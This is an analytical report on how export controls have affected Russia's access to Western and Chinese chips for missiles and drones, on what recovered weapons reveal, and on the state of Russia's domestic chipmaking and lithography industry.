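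Chip makers had attributed the chips in Russian weapons to old stock. Tiffany Scurry, AMD's chief compliance officer, said in 2024 that the parts investigators traced were often old, "sometimes decades old", Army Technology reports. At a Senate hearing that September, witnesses from four chip companies said they knew of no chips made after the invasion that had reached Russian weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The manufacturing dates of parts in the Geran-4 rule out old stock as the explanation for that drone. A five-month-old chip is also unlikely to have been salvaged from a dishwasher, and Hayes reports that nobody has found direct evidence of such salvage.

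Old stock does help to explain the foreign parts in a Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia fired in August 2024. CAR gives production years for 466 of the missile's parts. Russian parts made up 29 percent of those from 2021 and 90 percent of those from 2023. The Russian parts from 2023 were 45 percent of the 466, or about 210, which implies that only about 23 foreign parts were from that year. Almost no foreign parts were from 2024, so nearly all the others, perhaps 200, must have been made before 2023. Some of the 23 may have been Chinese or Belarusian parts that no coalition country restricted.

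The drone factory's use of new chips suggests that it buys them as needed rather than drawing on a large reserve. If so, a complete cut-off would affect production within months. But the factory could also be using new deliveries while keeping older chips for an emergency, and examining wrecked drones would not reveal such a reserve.

The dates also do not show which enforcement measures worked. The United States had stopped adding companies to the Entity List by the time the chips from early 2026 left their factories, but it was still adding companies when the chips from 2024 reached Russia.

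### From a chip to its buyer

When CAR asks a manufacturer who bought a batch of chips, the manufacturer usually names a distributor, which may be able to name its own customers. CAR has traced hundreds of supply chains to a handful of large distributors, so governments could concentrate their checks on those companies.

Russia also fires North Korean missiles at Ukraine, and in 2024 CAR found parts from the same European company in three of them. The company had legally exported the parts to a distributor in Hong Kong. For parts in a missile from March, the trace led to three Chinese wholesalers. One of them had also bought the kind of parts CAR found in missiles from September, which made it a stronger lead. CAR still could not document how the parts got from China to North Korea.

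Traces often end this way because manufacturers do not put a serial number on each ordinary chip, and a distributor may split one batch among many customers. SIM cards are easier to trace because each has its own number. Yurchenko describes eight Lithuanian SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025. The operator could establish that they had been bought and activated in 2024. To trace chips, investigators also need shipping records, such as those for the Geran-2's antennas.

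Tracing also requires companies to disclose information about their customers, and one executive at the Senate hearing said this raised confidentiality problems. CTS did not respond to repeated questions about the Geran-4.

Finding a chip in a recovered weapon does not show that its manufacturer knew where it was going. Hayes reports no evidence that the manufacturers CAR has traced knew before the sale that their parts would go into these weapons, or that they exported the parts directly to Russia after the invasion.

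### Counterfeits

CAR asked manufacturers to authenticate parts from the weapons it examined. About 20 percent of the identified parts in Russian weapons were confirmed or suspected counterfeits, compared with 16 percent in Iranian weapons and 52 percent in North Korean missiles, according to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026). Vlasiuk estimates that around 30 percent of Western-branded chips in Russian weapons are counterfeit, but his estimate includes unauthorised extra production at Western companies' own factories in Asia.

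A photograph can sometimes expose a counterfeit chip, for example if the logo or lettering is wrong or the date code is from before the company existed. Good copies are harder to detect. RUSI's researchers compared the parts they found with manufacturers' descriptions and serial numbers, but they assumed that most were genuine and wrote that X-rays would be needed to confirm it (*矽生命線*, the Chinese edition of their study, 2022).

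If CAR's 20 percent rate applied to the Geran-4, about 15 of its 76 American-branded parts would be counterfeit. The other 61 would still make up 62 percent of its foreign parts. Counterfeiting makes the American share uncertain but probably does not change the general result.

The date codes could also be fake, because a dealer can print a new date on an old chip. In the Geran-4, parts from at least three companies (CTS, Vishay and STMicroelectronics) carry 2026 dates. Suppose that each company's dates are either all fake or all genuine, and that they have a 20 percent chance of being fake, independently of the other companies' dates. The chance that all three companies' dates are fake is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The true chance is higher if one dishonest dealer supplied all the parts, but at least one of the dates is probably genuine.

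### What the counts do and do not measure

A count of parts gives a two-dollar diode the same weight as a processor or a jet engine. Many of the foreign components that RUSI found cost only a few dollars, according to Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank*. Suppose a drone contains 76 American chips at $4 each and one Chinese engine worth $8,000. The American chips would make up 76 of the 77 parts but less than 4 percent of their total value. Neither figure shows how badly Russia needs the chips, which depends on whether it can buy substitutes elsewhere.

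These counts normally classify chips by the nationality of the brand, not the place of manufacture. The Geran-4's STMicroelectronics microcontroller counts as Swiss because the company has its headquarters in Switzerland, but the markings show that a factory in Malaysia assembled and tested it. Press reports can also get the brand's nationality wrong. TechRadar names Winbond and DM&P among the Iskander's American suppliers, although both companies are Taiwanese.

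Counting whole units instead of the parts inside them can change which country appears to be the main supplier. A Chinese company builds the Geran-4's flight computer specially for the Alabuga plant, so the computer counts as Chinese in a list of units. But American companies made more than three-quarters of its electronic components, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026). These components may have reached Russia only inside the finished computer, just as the Austrian motion sensor in the Geran-2 probably arrived inside a servo drive.

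CAR finds American brands on only a third of the components it has documented in Russian missiles and drones, compared with 56 to 78 percent in the 2026 weapons. CAR's figure is lower partly because it is a share of all components, including Russian and unidentified ones. In one sample, 53 percent of missile components and 68 percent of drone components were foreign. If those proportions held across CAR's records, American brands would account for 49 to 63 percent of the foreign components.

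Wrecks also reveal little about the total trade. Vlasiuk roughly estimated that Russia received 2.2 million imported electronic components in 2025. But the approximately 34,000 Geran-2 drones Russia launched that year would have needed about 3.8 million foreign parts, even at 112 per drone, the lower of the two published counts. His estimate may leave out chips that arrive inside finished units, or it may be too low. The 3.8 million figure covers only one type of weapon and may include parts Russia bought in earlier years.

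### Which wrecks and which findings become public

Investigators can examine only what they recover in reasonable condition. One of the two Geran-5s that Ukrainian forces shot down in January 2026 was too badly damaged to be much use. Byrne said in 2024 that Ukraine was recovering and dismantling fewer Russian systems than at the start of the war. Weapons that Russia fires often are also more likely to be examined than those it keeps in reserve.

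CAR could identify the brand of just over 1,400 of nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones. Large Western companies mark most of their chips clearly and publish detailed data sheets, so their products are probably over-represented among the parts that examiners can identify.

Ukraine also has a strong interest in publicising Western parts, because it wants Western governments to tighten the controls. Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, reports that Vlasiuk showed reporters missile components on 25 August, with small flags marking their countries of origin. A week later he was in Washington to lobby for a sanctions bill. Sybiha gave his counts while urging the EU to ban exports to Russia of alumina, the raw material for aluminium.

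HUR also reports Chinese and Russian parts, and CAR's own fieldwork confirms that Russian weapons contain many Western-branded chips, so selective attention is a greater risk than invented findings. Ukrainian officials may focus on weapons with a lot of American electronics, which could make the American share look higher than it is across all the weapons Russia uses. The date-code evidence would still hold, since one genuine chip from March 2026 is enough to prove that some leakage continued that spring.

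## Whether the controls reduced Russia's weapons output

Arguments about whether the controls worked often mix up three questions: whether Russia got fewer chips, whether it made fewer weapons, and whether its weapons became worse or more expensive. The answers can differ because weapons use only a small part of what Russia imports. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* gives HUR's estimate that Russia was making about 4,000 jet-powered drones a month in October 2026. If each had 98 foreign parts, like the Geran-4 from August, the factories needed about 400,000 parts a month. At $10 each, the parts would cost $4 million a month, around 1 percent of what Russia was spending on high priority goods in early 2025. Russia could lose half its imports and still have enough parts for these drones, provided the remaining imports included the right ones.

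### Missile production

Most public figures on Russian missile production come from HUR, and they show steep growth.

| Period | Iskander-M (ballistic), per month | Kh-101 (cruise), per month | Kalibr (cruise), per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | 3 | – | – |
| November 2023 | 30 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 40 | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | 60 to 70 | up to 60 | up to 30 |
| December 2025 | 50 | – | – |
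| July 2026 | 65 | 87 | 29 |

The figures for 2022, 2023 and December 2025 come from UNITED24 Media, and those for May 2024 and for the Iskander-M in mid-2025 come from The Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s ballistic missile production up at least 66% over past year*. The cruise missile figures for June 2025 come from RBC-Ukraine, and the July 2026 row comes from The Kyiv Independent's *How many more missiles does Russia have*. The apparent dip in December 2025 may only reflect how rough the estimates are.

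In October 2026 HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, estimated that Russia could produce more than 200 missiles a month, including up to 110 ballistic missiles, according to h.ua's *Росія нарощує запаси ракет і випускає понад 200 одиниць на місяць* (2026). About 40 of the 110 are air-defence missiles that Russia has modified to hit ground targets.

Estimates for the Kh-101 missile agree fairly well. Euromaidan Press' *Russia aims to produce 633 Kh-101 missiles in 2025, investigation finds* (2025) reports a planned increase from 56 a year to 633. The London think tank RUSI cites a Russian plan for 560 that year, according to defence-industry.eu's *How many cruise and ballistic missiles can Russia’s defence industry produce?*. If Russia came close to either plan, output has grown roughly tenfold.

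Estimates for the Iskander-M differ much more. RUSI cites a plan for 750 in 2025, while RBC-Ukraine cites The Economist's figure of over 1,400 a year. *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?*, from the newsletter Missile Matters, is more sceptical and notes that Ukraine has an interest in high figures because they add urgency to its requests for interceptors.

Launches provide a check on these estimates, since over any period

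production = missiles fired + change in the stockpile

Missile Matters estimates that Russia fired at most 350 to 400 Iskander-Ms at Ukraine in 2025. According to HUR figures cited in Militarnyi's *Strikes Against the Military Industry and Sanctions Derail Russia’s Plans*, the stockpile stayed at 200 to 250 missiles from July 2025 to mid-April 2026. If it was also steady in early 2025, Russia built roughly as many missiles as it fired that year, or about half of the 720 or more that HUR's monthly production estimate implies. Some launches, especially near the front, go unreported, but probably not hundreds.

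HUR's more recent figures look more credible. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track*, Russia fired 61 ballistic missiles in April 2026, 107 in May, 134 in June and 198 in July, a total of 500. At 110 a month, it would have built 440. The stockpile of Iskander-Ms also fell, to a little over 100 in mid-July, which could account for the remaining 60. Missile Matters puts capacity in mid-2026 at 600 to 800 a year for the Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal together, while HUR's figure of 65 Iskander-Ms a month equals 780 a year. The sceptical and official estimates are therefore now close, though both rely on Ukrainian data.

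### The jump in jet drones

Russia began using jet-powered attack drones in January 2024 but took about two and a half years to produce them on a large scale. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia began setting up production of the Geran-3 in early 2025, then dropped it because faster Ukrainian interceptor drones could catch it. Russia tested the Geran-4 in the last three months of 2025 and introduced the Geran-5 in January 2026. By early September it was reportedly making a combined total of about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, and HUR's October estimate was 4,000.

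Launch counts support an increase of about that size. Ukraine's air force counted 2,800 jet drones in August, according to Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026), and h.ua reports more than 4,000 in October. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones of all kinds in November and classes 44 percent as jet-powered, or about 2,800. That count covers only night attacks, so the drop from October may not be real. Russia also holds about 6,200 Gerans in reserve, so monthly launches need not match production.

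HUR's larger estimate of 10,000 drones a month includes unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones. Only about 6,000 are jet drones or ordinary Geran-2s.

The jump is strong evidence that chips were not limiting drone production in 2026. Most of the foreign parts in the Geran-4 and Geran-5 are American, so output rose fastest in weapons that rely heavily on chips Russia is not supposed to have. Ukraine can buy the same chips legally and developed one of the first jet drones two years ago, but according to The Wall Street Journal's account in Meduza, it lacks the resources and capacity to mass-produce them. Factories, engines and money seem to have mattered more than legal access to electronics.

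### Chinese parts and Chinese-built computers

By May 2026, Chinese components made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics that experts identified in Geran-2 drones, according to Shumlianskyi. Russia can buy these parts outside the grey market, which makes them cheaper and easier to get.

Russia has replaced some Western components more slowly than others. UNITED24 Media compared Geran-2 drones from 2025 and 2026 and found that both used the same family of STMicroelectronics microcontrollers to process speed, altitude and navigation data. Both also had an American interface driver and a British chip that connects the drone's systems, and those in the later drone were from 2025. A factory can change its supplier of connectors or simple power parts fairly easily. Changing the microcontroller usually means adapting the flight software and testing it again, which probably explains why Russia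 has been slower to replace those chips.

Only about 10 percent of the foreign parts in the newer jet drones are Chinese. This could still be consistent with Russia steadily replacing Western chips. The designers of a new drone may start with the parts they know best and look for substitutes later, whereas engineers have had years to modify the older Geran-2.

The low figure also does not show how much of the work Chinese companies do. Shumlianskyi reports that the Geran-5's flight computer, like the Geran-4's, is made in China for the Alabuga plant and comes with navigation boards and processors, some of them Western. A Chinese company builds the Geran-5's power distribution unit to Alabuga's specifications. Both drones use a modem from Shenzhen Xingkai Technology to send video and receive commands. Alabuga previously relied on complete Chinese engines but now assembles the engines itself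 from Chinese parts.

A Chinese electronics company can buy American chips for its ordinary business, so Alabuga can avoid obtaining them one by one by ordering a finished computer. Customs figures for chips may not count those inside a computer, so a fall in Russia's chip imports could partly reflect a switch to buying assembled electronics.

Russia seems to have little trouble using Chinese components. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* finds that the country uses foreign help with "relatively little difficulty" when this requires only simple re-equipment, but has much more trouble when it has to reorganise its forces, for example to use Chinese satellite intelligence.

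### Civilian parts, redesign and priority for weapons

Russia's use of ordinary commercial chips makes the other adaptations easier. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the microcontrollers in drone guidance units are sold on Chinese e-commerce sites. Buyers order small batches and say the chips are for industrial or consumer products.

Russia also suspended production of the Kinzhal and the Kh-32 cruise missile in April 2026 and moved the money and components to missiles it considered more accurate. HUR's deputy chief, Vadym Skibitskyi, told RBC-Ukraine that this helped Russia make more ballistic missiles. The move suggests that some components were hard to buy, but these may have been rocket motors rather than chips, and the money may have mattered more than either.

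A HUR official told Radio Svoboda in August 2026 that the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, uses only Russian and Belarusian components. The official also said that Russia cannot build effective precision weapons without foreign parts, so the Oreshnik appears to be an exception.

Russia probably puts arms factories ahead of civilian buyers when chips are short, but the evidence is indirect. Shagina and Kilcrease found that carmakers ran short within weeks of the first controls, while FDD's Long War Journal (2022) concluded in December 2022 that Russia was still producing the Kh-101 cruise missile. The government may have reserved chips for missiles, or missile makers may simply have had bigger stocks. Facon (2026), in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions*, thinks that defence companies probably stockpiled foreign technology after 2014 because they expected tougher restrictions.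 She also notes that unsanctioned Russian commercial firms import components and supply them to the arms industry, so some imports that look civilian may end up in weapons.

### Whether Russia would have built more without the controls

Feldstein and Brauer argued in March 2024 that the controls had failed. Imports of transistors and microprocessors had fallen steeply in 2022 but then recovered to pre-war levels, and arms production had grown faster than experts expected. One Russian weapons manufacturer said he had "no problems" getting chips.

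The controls could have reduced Russia's weapons output even though output rose. For example, if a factory made 50 missiles in 2021 and 500 in 2025, but would have made 700 in 2025 without the controls, then the controls prevented 200 missiles even though output grew tenfold. Facon describes a surge in government orders and funding, new workshops, and arms factories that attracted thousands of workers by paying up to twice the national median wage. These changes would probably have raised output under almost any export controls.

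The 700 is hard to estimate. Russia's orders offer a rough guide, since they show what the defence ministry wanted and was willing to pay for. The ministry ordered 643 Iskander-Ms for 2025, according to procurement documents that Militarnyi obtained. If Russia built only 350 to 400, as the launches and the steady stockpile suggest, it fell 240 to 290 missiles short, or around 40 percent. Output in 2024 also seems to have been well below that year's order.

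This shortfall is the best available evidence that something limited missile production, but it does not show that chips were the cause. Militarnyi attributes it to both sanctions and Ukrainian attacks on Russian factories, without estimating the effect of each. A shortage of the chemicals used in solid missile fuel could have the same effect as a shortage of chips. Russia imports ammonium perchlorate, a main ingredient, and bought 70 percent of those imports from China in 2024. The ministry may also have ordered more missiles than Russia's factories could make even with unlimited parts.

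Monthly changes in launches do not separate the effect of the controls from other causes either. Militarnyi found that launches dropped sharply in March and April 2026, after Ukrainian missiles hit important plants in the Iskander-M supply chain. Missile Matters replies that the dip is within the data's normal variation and that launches recovered in May. It also suggests that monthly production may vary with the supply of foreign components, which would be an effect of the controls, but it does not test this.

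By July 2026 Russia was exceeding its production targets, with 65 Iskander-M missiles against a target of 60 and 87 Kh-101s against a target of 72. Any remaining shortage of parts did not keep production below target. However, officials may set targets based on the parts they expect to receive. If so, meeting the targets is little evidence of what Russia could have built with free access to chips.

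It is unclear whether chip shortages limited Russia's missile output in 2022. By HUR's figure, Russia built 36 Iskander-Ms in the first year of the war, which included the months when its imports of high priority goods fell by about half. By late 2023, after imports had recovered, output had risen to 30 a month. A chip shortage could explain this pattern, but so could the time a peacetime factory needs to hire staff and install machines. Distinguishing between these explanations would require monthly production figures for 2021. Russia also continued to produce the Kh-101, which suggests that any shortage was not general.

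Combat aircraft output has grown much more slowly than drone output. Russia's air force received eight Su-34 bombers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 12 to 14 in 2024, and HUR now estimates that industry can deliver up to 15 a year, along with up to 12 Su-35S fighters, according to h.ua. Facon reports that shortages of specific components have caused visible problems in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding, the space programme and precision targeting instruments. These products are complex and have long supply chains, so one missing part can delay production. But aircraft production is slow to expand even without shortages, and Su-34 deliveries did increase. The controls may have reduced Russia's output by a few aircraft a year.

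There is a reasonable case that the controls substantially reduced Russia's missile output in 2024 and 2025, but only a weak case that they did the same for drones in 2026. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how many weapons the controls kept Russia from making. Claims that they made no difference and claims that they prevented hundreds of missiles rely on the same incomplete evidence.

### Quality and cost

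Some Russian missiles have had serious defects. HUR told NV that Kh-101s sometimes fail to separate cleanly from their carrier aircraft, and that factories have had to take back whole batches. This sounds like a mechanical fault or rushed production, and HUR does not connect it to chips. HUR also does not blame chips for the poor accuracy that led Russia to suspend the Kinzhal. The missile's design or Ukrainian jamming could also explain that inaccuracy.

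The controls can reduce quality more directly by pushing buyers towards dealers not approved by any manufacturer, who may sell them counterfeits. Militarnyi takes the spread of counterfeits as a sign that sanctions work, and says that uncertified parts help explain why many North Korean missiles missed their targets in early 2024. But counterfeits are much less common in Russian weapons, so the effect there is probably smaller. Measuring it would require failure rates from before and after 2022.

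The Iskander-M seems to have become more effective in combat. RUSI's *Iskander* finds that Ukraine intercepted only 15 percent of these missiles in areas with Patriot air defences in 2024. The rate recovered briefly in mid-2025 and then fell again. A shortage of interceptors may explain part of the decline, but the figures do not suggest that worse electronics have made the missile easier to stop. The new jet drones are also faster and harder to shoot down than the Geran-2. Russian weapons are not generally worse than they were, though they might be better if Russia had free access to Western parts.

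Costs have certainly risen. Facon cites a RUSI report in which the Russian military acknowledged that sanctions had raised the price of microelectronic components by 30 percent. This adds little to the price of a cheap weapon. If a drone contains 98 foreign parts that used to cost $10 each, a 30 percent increase adds about $294, or 0.6 percent of the price of a $50,000 drone. Even if the parts had doubled in price, the drone would cost only 2 percent more. Higher prices for machine tools and complete assemblies matter more, and the arms industry also faces rising wages and heavy debts. The state may have to restructure or write off many of those debts, so the controls can strain the Russian budget without stopping production.

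Facon expects "slow degradation" rather than collapse, with less reliable weapons, disrupted production plans and more dependence on suppliers outside the West. She also warns against inferring too much from the industry's troubles, because it has long worked under difficult conditions and below the highest technical standards. Chinese electronics apparently do not match Western ones in satellites, but the best parts matter much less in a drone that flies for a few hours and then explodes.

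The clearest lasting change is Russia's dependence on China, which extends well beyond chips. Mike Monnik, who runs the drone security company DroneSec, told journalists that Russia's drone programme is "critically dependent" on Chinese components, including jet engines and onboard computers. UNITED24 Media reports that the small turbojets enter Russia as civilian goods. China could therefore disrupt Geran production more quickly than any coalition government, by stopping a few manufacturers from selling engines and flight computers to Alabuga. This dependence gives the Chinese government considerable power over Russia, but it has so far done little to reduce the number of drones that reach Ukraine.

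## Chipmaking equipment and Russia's domestic chip industry

Russia would depend much less on China and on Hong Kong traders if it could make its own chips. The coalition has tried to stop it from doing so by banning sales of chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

### Why machines are easier to deny than chips

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, or photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or deposit a film of metal. Workers then cut the wafer into chips and package them. A factory needs all of these machines to make a finished chip.

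A suitcase can hold hundreds of chips, as Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia* (2024) notes, but a used etching machine that C4ADS (2025), a Washington research group, traced to Russia weighed almost six tonnes. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, says fewer than ten companies can make lithography machines, according to TrendForce's *Russia's First 350nm Lithography Machine Receives Orders, 130nm Model to Follow* (2025). The main ones are ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan, all in coalition countries.

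Unlike a chip, which works for years without its maker's help, a lithography machine needs spare parts and visits from trained engineers. Its manufacturer therefore usually knows where it is and can stop supporting it. The factory that uses the machine also needs a steady supply of wafers, photomasks and chemicals.

The chipmaking machines that Russia already has can run for decades. An export ban works mainly by making them harder to repair and replace, so its effects take years to appear. Dealers also trade old machines that manufacturers no longer service or track.

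### What Russian factories make

Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, is in Zelenograd, near Moscow, and belongs to the Element group. According to Denis Shamiryan, a lithography specialist cited by the independent Russian news outlet The Insider, Mikron mass-produces chips at 180 nanometres, contrary to Shagina and Kilcrease's account, and makes small quantities at 90. Feldstein and Brauer's figure of 65 nanometres for Russian factories probably refers to Crocus NanoElectronics, a memory-chip plant that could carry out only half of the production steps itself. The Insider reports that sanctions put the plant out of business.

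Mikron makes up to 4 billion chips a year, and its only civilian products are chips for bank cards and passports. Even at one square millimetre each, 4 billion chips would fill about 130,000 wafers 200 millimetres across, so most of them must be tiny and simple.

Angstrem, also in Zelenograd, makes chips that are used alongside Western ones on a circuit board in the Iskander missile. Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites the restrictions the United States placed on sales to Angstrem in 2016 as an example of sanctions exploiting Russian chipmakers' dependence on foreign equipment. A company with a similar name, Angstrem-T, bought complete production lines from an AMD factory in Dresden in the late 2000s. It planned to make chips at 130 and 90 nanometres but never did, and it went bankrupt in 2019.

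Several smaller plants serve the military. NZPP Vostok in Novosibirsk still makes 64-kilobit memory chips, and its customers include a plant that produces nuclear munitions. Memory chips from another Russian company, Milandr, go into S-300 and Pantsir air-defence systems. The Insider suggests that arms makers keep buying such old designs because they do not want to lose the few technologies in which Russia is independent. A chip's size also matters little in a large weapon.

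However, Russian chips cannot replace all foreign chips. According to heise's *Chip production*, researchers found that Russian cruise missiles contained Texas Instruments signal processors made at 40 nanometres or finer, which no Russian plant can make.

Russia's chip factories rely on foreign machines. In 2022, Mikron and three other organisations in Russia were reportedly operating five ASML lithography systems. ASML says it never sold Russia substantial amounts of equipment and does not service these machines. Nearly $3.5 million worth of photomasks for ASML systems still passed through Russian customs in 2023.

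### Miller's baseline from 2024

The fullest study of the industry's first years under the controls is *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia* (2024), by the historian Chris Miller for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Miller and C4ADS analysed Russian customs records from the invasion to July 2023.

Miller found that Russia's chip factories had kept running and mostly supplied the defence industry. He saw little sign that their efforts to raise output had succeeded, and thought the controls on tools and materials were probably the reason. The failure of Angstrem-T, which had been able to buy Western equipment, suggests that poor management or lack of money could also have limited output.

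Miller identified the factories' reliance on Western spare parts and materials as a weak point that governments should exploit. The records support this better for parts than for materials. Of the $90 million of chipmaking materials he found, suppliers declared $73 million, or 81 percent, to be of Chinese origin. Taiwan was next with $9 million. Coalition governments could act against the Taiwanese sales under their own laws, but they could stop the Chinese sales only by pressuring Chinese companies. Miller thought this might work, because such companies often comply when they face US punishment.

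Parts for old ASML machines are harder to replace with Chinese products, but Russian importers could still buy them through Chinese intermediaries. *Russian Firms Bought Dutch Microchip-Making Machine Parts via China* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the Dutch newspaper Trouw counted at least 170 such purchases between February 2022 and December 2023. The parts fit machines from the late 1990s and early 2000s.

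Russia also imported whole machines. South Korea's Jusung Engineering sold a $29 million shipment of chipmaking equipment to a Russian company, Enkor Group, in February 2023, almost a year after South Korea joined the coalition. Linton Technologies, a Chinese-owned company with operations in the United States, made nine sales to Enkor worth $30 million in total. These figures may overstate what reached chip factories, because solar-panel makers use similar machines. The Insider found a solar company, Hevel, among the buyers of the $150.5 million of goods Russia imported under the relevant customs code in 2023.

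Miller found that the price Russia paid for finished chips rose from $1,411 per kilogram in 2021 to $2,730 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China*. Some of the increase may be because Russia bought different kinds of chips.

### Processor designers without a factory

Baikal Electronics and MCST, which designs the Elbrus processors, lost their manufacturer when TSMC stopped shipping to Russia after the invasion. Miller thought Chinese factories might be secretly making chips for Russian designers, but found no evidence. Russian plants can make microcontrollers and specialised military and industrial processors, but according to the Carnegie Endowment they cannot make replacements for AMD and Intel server processors.

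MCST is now waiting for factories that do not yet exist. Its deputy director, Konstantin Trushkin, expects the first Russian 28-nanometre plants to open between 2028 and 2030, according to the computer news site Notebookcheck.

This is one of the clearest successes of the controls. A designer has to work with a particular factory for months to adapt a processor to its production process, whereas a trader can buy a finished microcontroller from a dealer who asks no questions. Few factories could have done the work, and TSMC had strong reasons to obey the controls. The effect on the war was probably small, since these processors went mostly to government customers in low volumes. They matter more to the coalition's other aim of setting Russia back technologically.

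### Old, second-hand and Chinese machines

By late 2026, more than half of the machines in Element's wafer plants were over 25 years old. *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, gives figures that the head of an Element subsidiary presented at an industry forum. Of the machines, 43 percent date from before 1990, 15 percent from the 1990s, and only 4 percent from 2020 or later. The year is unknown for 27 percent, so each of these shares could be higher.

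Element replied that a machine's age reflects the technology it was built for, not its condition. Its oldest production lines use wafers of 60 to 100 millimetres, for which nobody mass-produces new equipment. This is a fair point, and the 2022 controls did not make the machines old. But CNews also reports that sanctions have cut off spare parts and servicing, so wear now reduces the share of chips that work. Miller expected this kind of damage from pressure on spare parts, although measuring it would require figures from before and after 2022.

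Russian chipmakers have found some replacement machines on the second-hand market. C4ADS traced an etching machine made by the American company Applied Materials, which advertised the model between 2000 and 2002. The machine left Taoyuan, Taiwan, and the Hong Kong company Smart Kit sold it to a Russian importer in December 2023. A Belarusian company then appears to have delivered it to NM-Tekh, a Russian chipmaker under US sanctions. C4ADS linked the sale to the delivery because customs records for both listed the same weight, which is good evidence but not proof. Smart Kit had also sold Russia three used etching machines made by Lam Research, another American company. Neither manufacturer had any control over a machine it had sold decades earlier.

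China has become the more important source of chipmaking equipment. Contract Holding, a subsidiary of Element, used to buy equipment mainly for the group but now sells Chinese machines to other Russian companies. CNews reports that the company has delivered more than 100 machines and opened a subsidiary in China to check quality and manage shipping. The Russian technology site iXBT lists machines for implanting atoms, depositing films and testing chips among its products, but does not mention lithography.

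Russian companies make 84 percent of the materials that the country's electronics industry uses, but 90 percent of those Russian-made materials depend on foreign raw materials, according to CNews' *Российская микроэлектроника на 84% перешла на отечественные материалы* (2026). Only about 8 percent of the materials the industry uses are therefore made in Russia without foreign raw materials.

### Home-built lithography

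The Russian government wants domestic production to fill the rest of the gap. Shilov's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* gives the government's targets for chip production and finds the industry well behind them.

| Process node | State target for production | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | End of 2025 | Small quantities at Mikron, on imported machines |
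| 28 nm | 2027 | No plant; MCST expects the first in 2028 to 2030 |
| 14 nm | 2030 | No plant |

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) has made more progress with machines for older nodes. With the Belarusian company Planar, it has developed a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a technology from the 1990s. iXBT reports that the first production model is due to reach the Moscow factory Mapper in December 2026, and that the next will go to a company in the Element group. The basic version costs 392 million roubles (about $5 million), and comparable foreign machines cost 40 to 60 percent more. Each ZNTC machine takes about 18 months to build.

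The machine could be useful for power and automotive electronics. It would be a step backwards for Mikron, which already makes chips with finer features on imported equipment. Russia would gain a more secure supply, but the technology would be older.

ZNTC's next machine is for 130 nanometres, and official accounts differ on how far along it is. *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, announced that Russia and Belarus had built a prototype with a specially developed laser. The same day, the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said development was still moving towards completion, according to *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (RIA Novosti, 2026). Both can be right if the prototype works but has not passed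 its tests. *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* (Shilov, 2026) reports that internal testing was under way in October. ZNTC plans to start production in 2027, but Shilov considers volume production unlikely before 2029.

Longer-term plans look much less realistic. *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* describes a plan for machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, as ASML's most advanced models do. The first, due by 2028, would make 40-nanometre chips but process little more than five wafers an hour and expose at most 3 by 3 millimetres at a time. ZNTC's 350-nanometre machine processes up to 43 wafers of 200 millimetres an hour and exposes an area more than 50 times as large.

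### Whether the pressure built an industry

Critics of export controls predict that a country cut off from foreign technology will build its own, and the Russian government has tried to do so. In July 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin described its policy as localising the whole chipmaking chain, RIA Novosti reports. From 2027, companies that build or modernise chip plants with state money must use at least 30 percent Russian equipment, rising to 50 percent by 2030, according to CNews' *Власти заставят микроэлектронные компании использовать не менее 30% российского оборудования* (2026). The ministry has not explained whether the quota will be measured by the number of machines or by money spent. Manturov also claims that Russian companies have learned to make about 60 critical materials in three years.

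Some of this work would probably have happened without the export controls. ZNTC began developing chipmaking equipment in 2021, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026), before the main controls existed. The controls probably made the government more willing to fund the work and factories more willing to buy the resulting equipment.

The industry's finances do not suggest a boom. In January 2026 the state-controlled bank Sberbank bought 41.9 percent of the microelectronics manufacturer Element for 27 billion roubles (about $350 million), according to Interfax's *Sber buys 41.9% of Element Group for 27 bln rubles* (2026). Most of the shares came from the investment group Sistema, which sold its entire stake. The state arms group Rostec kept 41.66 percent, according to www1.ru's *Chips are needed for airplanes, helicopters and UAVs* (2026). Before the sale,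 a banking source told the newspaper Kommersant that Sberbank wanted to combine the industry into one large company, according to Interfax's *Sberbank may buy out AFK Sistema's stake in microelectronics manufacturer Element* (2025).

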